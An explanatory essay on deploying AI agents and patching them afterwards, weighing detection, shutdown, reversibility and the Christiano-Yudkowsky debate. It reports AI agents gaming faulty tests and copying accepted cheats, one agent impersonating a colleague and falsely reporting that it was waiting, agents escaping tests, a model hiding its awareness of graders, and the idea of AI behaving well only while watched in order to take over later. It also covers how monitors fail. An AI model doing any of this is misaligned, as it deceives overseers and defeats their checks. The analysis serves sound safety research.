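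From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, including how serious each one was and which products it affected. They may wait until users have had a chance to install the patch if publishing sooner would be too risky. Many silent fixes to apps and other installed software will therefore become illegal in the EU. The rule probably won't cover an agent that customers reach only through a website, although its maker can most easily publish without putting anyone at risk.

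## Whether failures stay small enough to recover from

Launching an agent first and patching it later is safe enough if four conditions hold: people notice failures in time, they can stop or change the agent everywhere it runs, they can undo the harm or compensate for it, and the lessons still apply when the next, more capable agent arrives.

A strong premise can sometimes make up for a weak one. A nine-day delay in noticing the missing invoices is nearly harmless, because the accountant can restore them herself from the email company's thirty-day bin. If she took 85 days to notice, which is the shortest estimate for one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the invoices would have been gone from the bin for almost two months.

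### Noticing failures in time

A company that hosts its agent has the logs, and if it has many customers, some of them will run into a rare fault soon after launch. There is also some evidence that signs of an error appear before it does damage. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed.

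In 88% of the runs that contained this evidence, no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged some problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error. Wang and colleagues describe an agent told to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

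Mistakes also tended to happen early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. These runs were short, often only a few dozen steps. If the same proportions held for an agent that works for four days, it would typically build on an unnoticed mistake for more than two and a half days.

The study probably understates how well agents notice their own mistakes, because it includes only failed runs. If an agent noticed and corrected a mistake, the run would usually have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

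Failures that look like normal use are a harder problem. An agent that deletes 47 duplicate emails and one that deletes 47 invoices produce almost the same log. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains a serious failure of this kind, and a monitor catches 95% of these failures but also flags 1% of ordinary tasks. In a million tasks, it would raise about 10,100 alarms, but only 95 would be real, so staff could dismiss every alarm and be right 99% of the time.

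A company can improve on this by checking results as well as actions. For example, a second model that had no part in the work could compare what the customer requested with what changed. Wang and colleagues judged that independent checks like this would have covered most of the failures they studied, though they did not run any. Such a check should catch missing invoices, but it would be less likely to catch an agent that keeps choosing the more expensive of two suppliers, because the checker would have to know the prices.

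### Stopping every copy

The premise that a failing agent can be stopped has the best support, at least for hosted agents. OpenAI can halt a research model's output in 35 seconds, and Replit could separate its customers' databases without asking them to install anything. But stopping an agent also requires knowing where all the copies are. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI took six days to find a copy it had missed.

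The repair channel can also break. *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars that could receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander never received another update. A reader fairly replied that engineers could have caught this mistake on Earth, but the same is true of many bad updates. A company takes a similar risk when it lets an agent modify the systems used to update that agent.

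None of this helps with downloadable weights. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model built for agents, and promised to release the full weights by 4 November. By the company's figures, the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot can change the version it hosts but can't take back weights others have downloaded.

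*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model trails closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

A closed company's decision to hold back a dangerous ability may therefore protect the public for only a few months. That estimate is rough, since general scores don't show whether two models are equally good at hacking or equally likely to misbehave. But a company can withdraw a hosted agent the same day it finds that the agent ignores instructions to stop. If the agent runs on published weights, the maker can release a better version, but people can go on using the old one for years.

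In practice, the situation is a little better, because most people will use a copy run by a hosting company, which can stop serving it. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, meaning roughly three trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the weights alone would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Banks, shops and email providers can also block agents they don't trust, as JPMorgan Chase and Amazon already do. These measures limit what most copies can do, but they would do little about a well-equipped group that wants to keep its own copy running. Smaller models of the same ability will probably follow.

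Patches for copies that people run themselves may also arrive too late. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that AI can turn published security fixes into working attacks before users receive the update.

### When one agent's failure spreads to others

Stopping one agent may not be enough if others have copied it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that each had one faulty automatic test. A correct program always failed that test, and the instructions forbade agents to write code just to get past it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

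In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

The gap between 44% and 2% doesn't by itself prove that agents were copying, because they influenced one another over several rounds. Smaller experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw are better evidence. With one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, adding a single accepted cheat to the team's shared record raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

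Cheating sometimes spread even after it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 (34%) cheated anyway. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Removing rejected cheats from the record would be the obvious fix, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

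When honest agents in the networks posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. Agents were much more likely to cheat despite a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat. In a smaller experiment, 82% did so, compared with 20% when nobody had marked the cheat as accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% for agents that had not seen one). The gap narrowed to 39% against 32% when a new agent took over with only the old one's notes. A company that discovers a spreading failure may therefore do better to restart its agents than to correct them.

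The results vary too much to give a general rate of spread. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the tests, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass. Agents on ordinary work will meet such problems less often, though the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved suggest that they do meet some.

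A long detection lag does much more damage when failures spread between agents. If each failing agent causes an average of 1.5 others to fail in the next round, one initial failure leads to about 58 new ones in the tenth round and about 3,300 in the twentieth. If the average is 0.8, the spread eventually stops, after an average of five failures in total. These rates are invented, but they show why a company would want to know whether each failure among its agents causes more or less than one other on average.

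### What people can undo

Whether people can repair the harm depends mostly on the kind of action.

| Kind of action | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone restores a deleted file from a backup | Little, if nobody needed the file in the meantime |
| Compensable | A supplier refunds a mistaken payment | Fees, delay, and perhaps a missed rent payment |
| Irreversible | An agent publishes a secret | Everyone who read it still knows it |

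The best support for this premise is that an agent's maker can often move an action up the table by making it easier to undo. The email company did this when it replaced permanent deletion with a thirty-day bin. Similarly, if an agent drafts a payment for approval instead of sending it, there is no payment to refund.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person responsible for the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed version. A log of the agent's actions is therefore not enough, since it can show that a file was deleted without containing the file.

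They then graded 536 tools that agents can use, from 20 software servers. They put 333 in the lowest class, for actions such as reading that leave nothing to undo. Of the other 203, 115 (57%) went in the least reversible class and 49 (24%) in the two classes for actions that can be reversed exactly or almost exactly. These grades are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, and agreed with 75, rated 67 tools as harder to undo and rated six as easier. The grades also describe what tools can do, not how often agents use them, so they can't make up for the missing data in the Agent Incident Registry, whose sources rarely stated whether damage was reversible.

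Restoring a backup can delete work added since it was made. If an agent spoils a shared document on Monday and a colleague adds three pages on Tuesday, restoring the copy from before the agent's edit deletes the three pages. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a method that merged the old version with later changes kept both the restored text and the later changes when they were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, it left the decision to a person.

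Researchers have been working on undo for agents since at least 2024, when *GoEX* (2024) proposed letting agents act first and having people check and reverse the results. Several newer systems decide beforehand:

- *L3M* (2026) grades each tool by the least reversible thing it can do, and saves a file's old contents before an agent changes it.
- *POLAR* (2026) searches for a way back before it allows an action. A step that exactly reverses the action keeps its full weight w, a step that only compensates gets w × (1 − loss), and an action with an outside side effect gets zero. If w is 1 and cancelling a booking forfeits a fifth of its value, the score is 0.8.
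- *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's memory and its working environment together, and keeps a record of what went wrong so that the agent can try something else.

That record matters because an agent that returns to an earlier point may repeat its mistake. Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's state would have been enough to recover in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. They also warn that an agent restored from a checkpoint can repeat a payment.

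Few systems have any of this yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls for explicit permission before any action whose effects cannot be offset afterward, and acknowledges that current products fall furthest short of its design on rollback.

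No technique can undo a disclosure, so it has to be prevented. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when different rules would have required approval. One rule required it whenever an agent that had read data was about to contact an unapproved destination. This rule would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval before changes. The first rule would have stopped the other 11 because it treated visiting a web page as a possible leak.

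This protection would have required about 1.6 approval requests per ordinary run. Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would have to answer about 31 requests, and would probably soon stop reading them. The simpler rule triggered almost as many requests, so most of the burden comes from requiring approval for changes at all. Requiring it only for irreversible actions should reduce the number of requests, provided the actions are graded correctly.

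Limits on damage are useful when people can't undo it. Suppose each customer's agent may spend at most $200 a day without approval. If a fault goes unnoticed for nine days, no customer can lose more than $1,800. But the company's customers all use the same model, so one fault can affect many of them, and 100,000 customers could lose a total of $180 million. The company would also need a limit on total losses, such as an automatic pause when spending across all accounts suddenly jumps.

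### Whether the lessons carry over

The first three premises concern an agent that people can still control. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment also depends on the fourth premise, because it assumes that AI will improve gradually enough for the lessons of one release to apply to the next. The experiments on fixes partly support this assumption. Training on reasons carried over to new situations, but other fixes worked only in cases like those that prompted them.

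Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the opposing case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler explains in a review that the book distinguishes between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before, but those ideas have to work on the first attempt after.

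Yudkowsky argues in a 2026 essay that earlier tests are a poor guide. NASA tested the Mars Observer probe on Earth, knew the relevant physics and had experience from previous missions, yet lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was a slow leak of fuel vapour during eleven months in space, which no ground test had reproduced. AI systems add a further difficulty because they can reason about their situation. A system could behave well while the stakes are low, just as a thief might handle ten dollars honestly in order to be trusted with a billion.

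In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that there is a first critical try that people have to get right, and that AI could permanently disempower humanity. He disagrees that people can't learn much beforehand. He expects an AI able to do something extremely dangerous to follow others that could do something slightly less impressive. He argues that training rewards a model for showing what it can do, so it would tend to select against one that hid its abilities. He also thinks researchers can study deception in weak models, and that AI systems will be helping with safety research before they can overpower anyone.

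Yudkowsky answers that he never denied people could learn from earlier systems, but he doubts they will learn enough. He also thinks gradual progress is little comfort if it outpaces the response. German troops entered France gradually in 1940, one unit after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between units.

Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* separates claims that people making this argument often treat as one. Every action that could end in disaster is a critical try in some sense, including drinking from a bottle of water that might be poisoned, so calling something a critical try doesn't show that it is likely to fail. People landed on the Moon at the first attempt because they had learned enough in similar, less dangerous conditions. The worry about AI is that no less dangerous conditions will be similar enough to learn what is needed.

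Carlsmith also points out that a critical try could involve many agents rather than one all-powerful AI. Together they could become able to disempower people, either by coordinating or by seeking power separately at around the same time. He thinks people may be able to keep any single system from becoming that powerful, but will find it harder to do this with a group, because they may need some powerful agents to restrain others. Vaid's results bear on how well that would work. If one agent's misconduct makes others more likely to misbehave, having agents watch each other protects people less than it seems to. Such a system is safer if better training removes the effect, as it may have with Claude Opus 5.5.

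### What each side expects to see

| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| How do dangerous abilities arrive? | In steps, with weaker versions first | Possibly in sharp jumps, and too fast to correct in any case |
| What will weak systems reveal? | Most of the important problems, in forms that people can study | Some problems, but not what a system does once it could win |
| What happens to safety methods as AI improves? | Researchers adapt them as they go | Many that seemed to work fail when the stakes become real |
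| Can AI help with safety in time? | Yes, well before it is catastrophically dangerous | Relying on it is another plan that may fail with no second chance |

Christiano and Yudkowsky have tried to find evidence that would favour one side. In late 2021, they discussed EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from very little play. Yudkowsky wrote that the reported result, if true, seemed to falsify Christiano's view of modern AI because it looked like a sudden jump. A few weeks earlier, he had counted another result as slight evidence for Christiano. Single results like these can't settle much, since almost any trend has a few jumps.

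The failures of 2026 fit Christiano's expectations fairly well. Agents broke out of tests and attacked other organizations while they were still weak enough for people to stop them, and they often described what they were doing. Companies then built tests and monitors from those failures. But Yudkowsky also expects weaker systems to fail visibly, so the incidents don't count strongly against him. Less encouragingly, Astra's written reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's, and Opus 5 sometimes took a possible grader into account without writing that it was doing so.

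A better test would be to see how well safeguards built for one generation of models work, unchanged, on the next. If they usually hold, or fail in small ways that people notice, that supports Christiano. If they look sound but fail suddenly once a model is capable enough to get round them, that supports Yudkowsky. Even a long run of good results would leave some doubt, because nobody can safely test how a model behaves when it really could take over.

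The two sides therefore agree that some failures would allow no second attempt, and that experiments before then are useful. They disagree about how much the lessons transfer and how quickly AI will go from being correctable to not being correctable. Lawfare's review of the book lists what happens before the first superhuman system among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled. The two sides also draw different conclusions from that uncertainty. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that a decent chance of extinction is a reason to wait until people know how to avoid it, while OpenAI treats uncertainty as a reason to learn by deploying.

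Christiano's position only partly supports the launch-and-patch cycle. He expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments, but he also thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it. Customers complain about missing invoices and unwanted bookings, but they have no reason to complain about an agent that behaves well because it expects to be checked. A company will learn about that problem only if it pays people to look for it.
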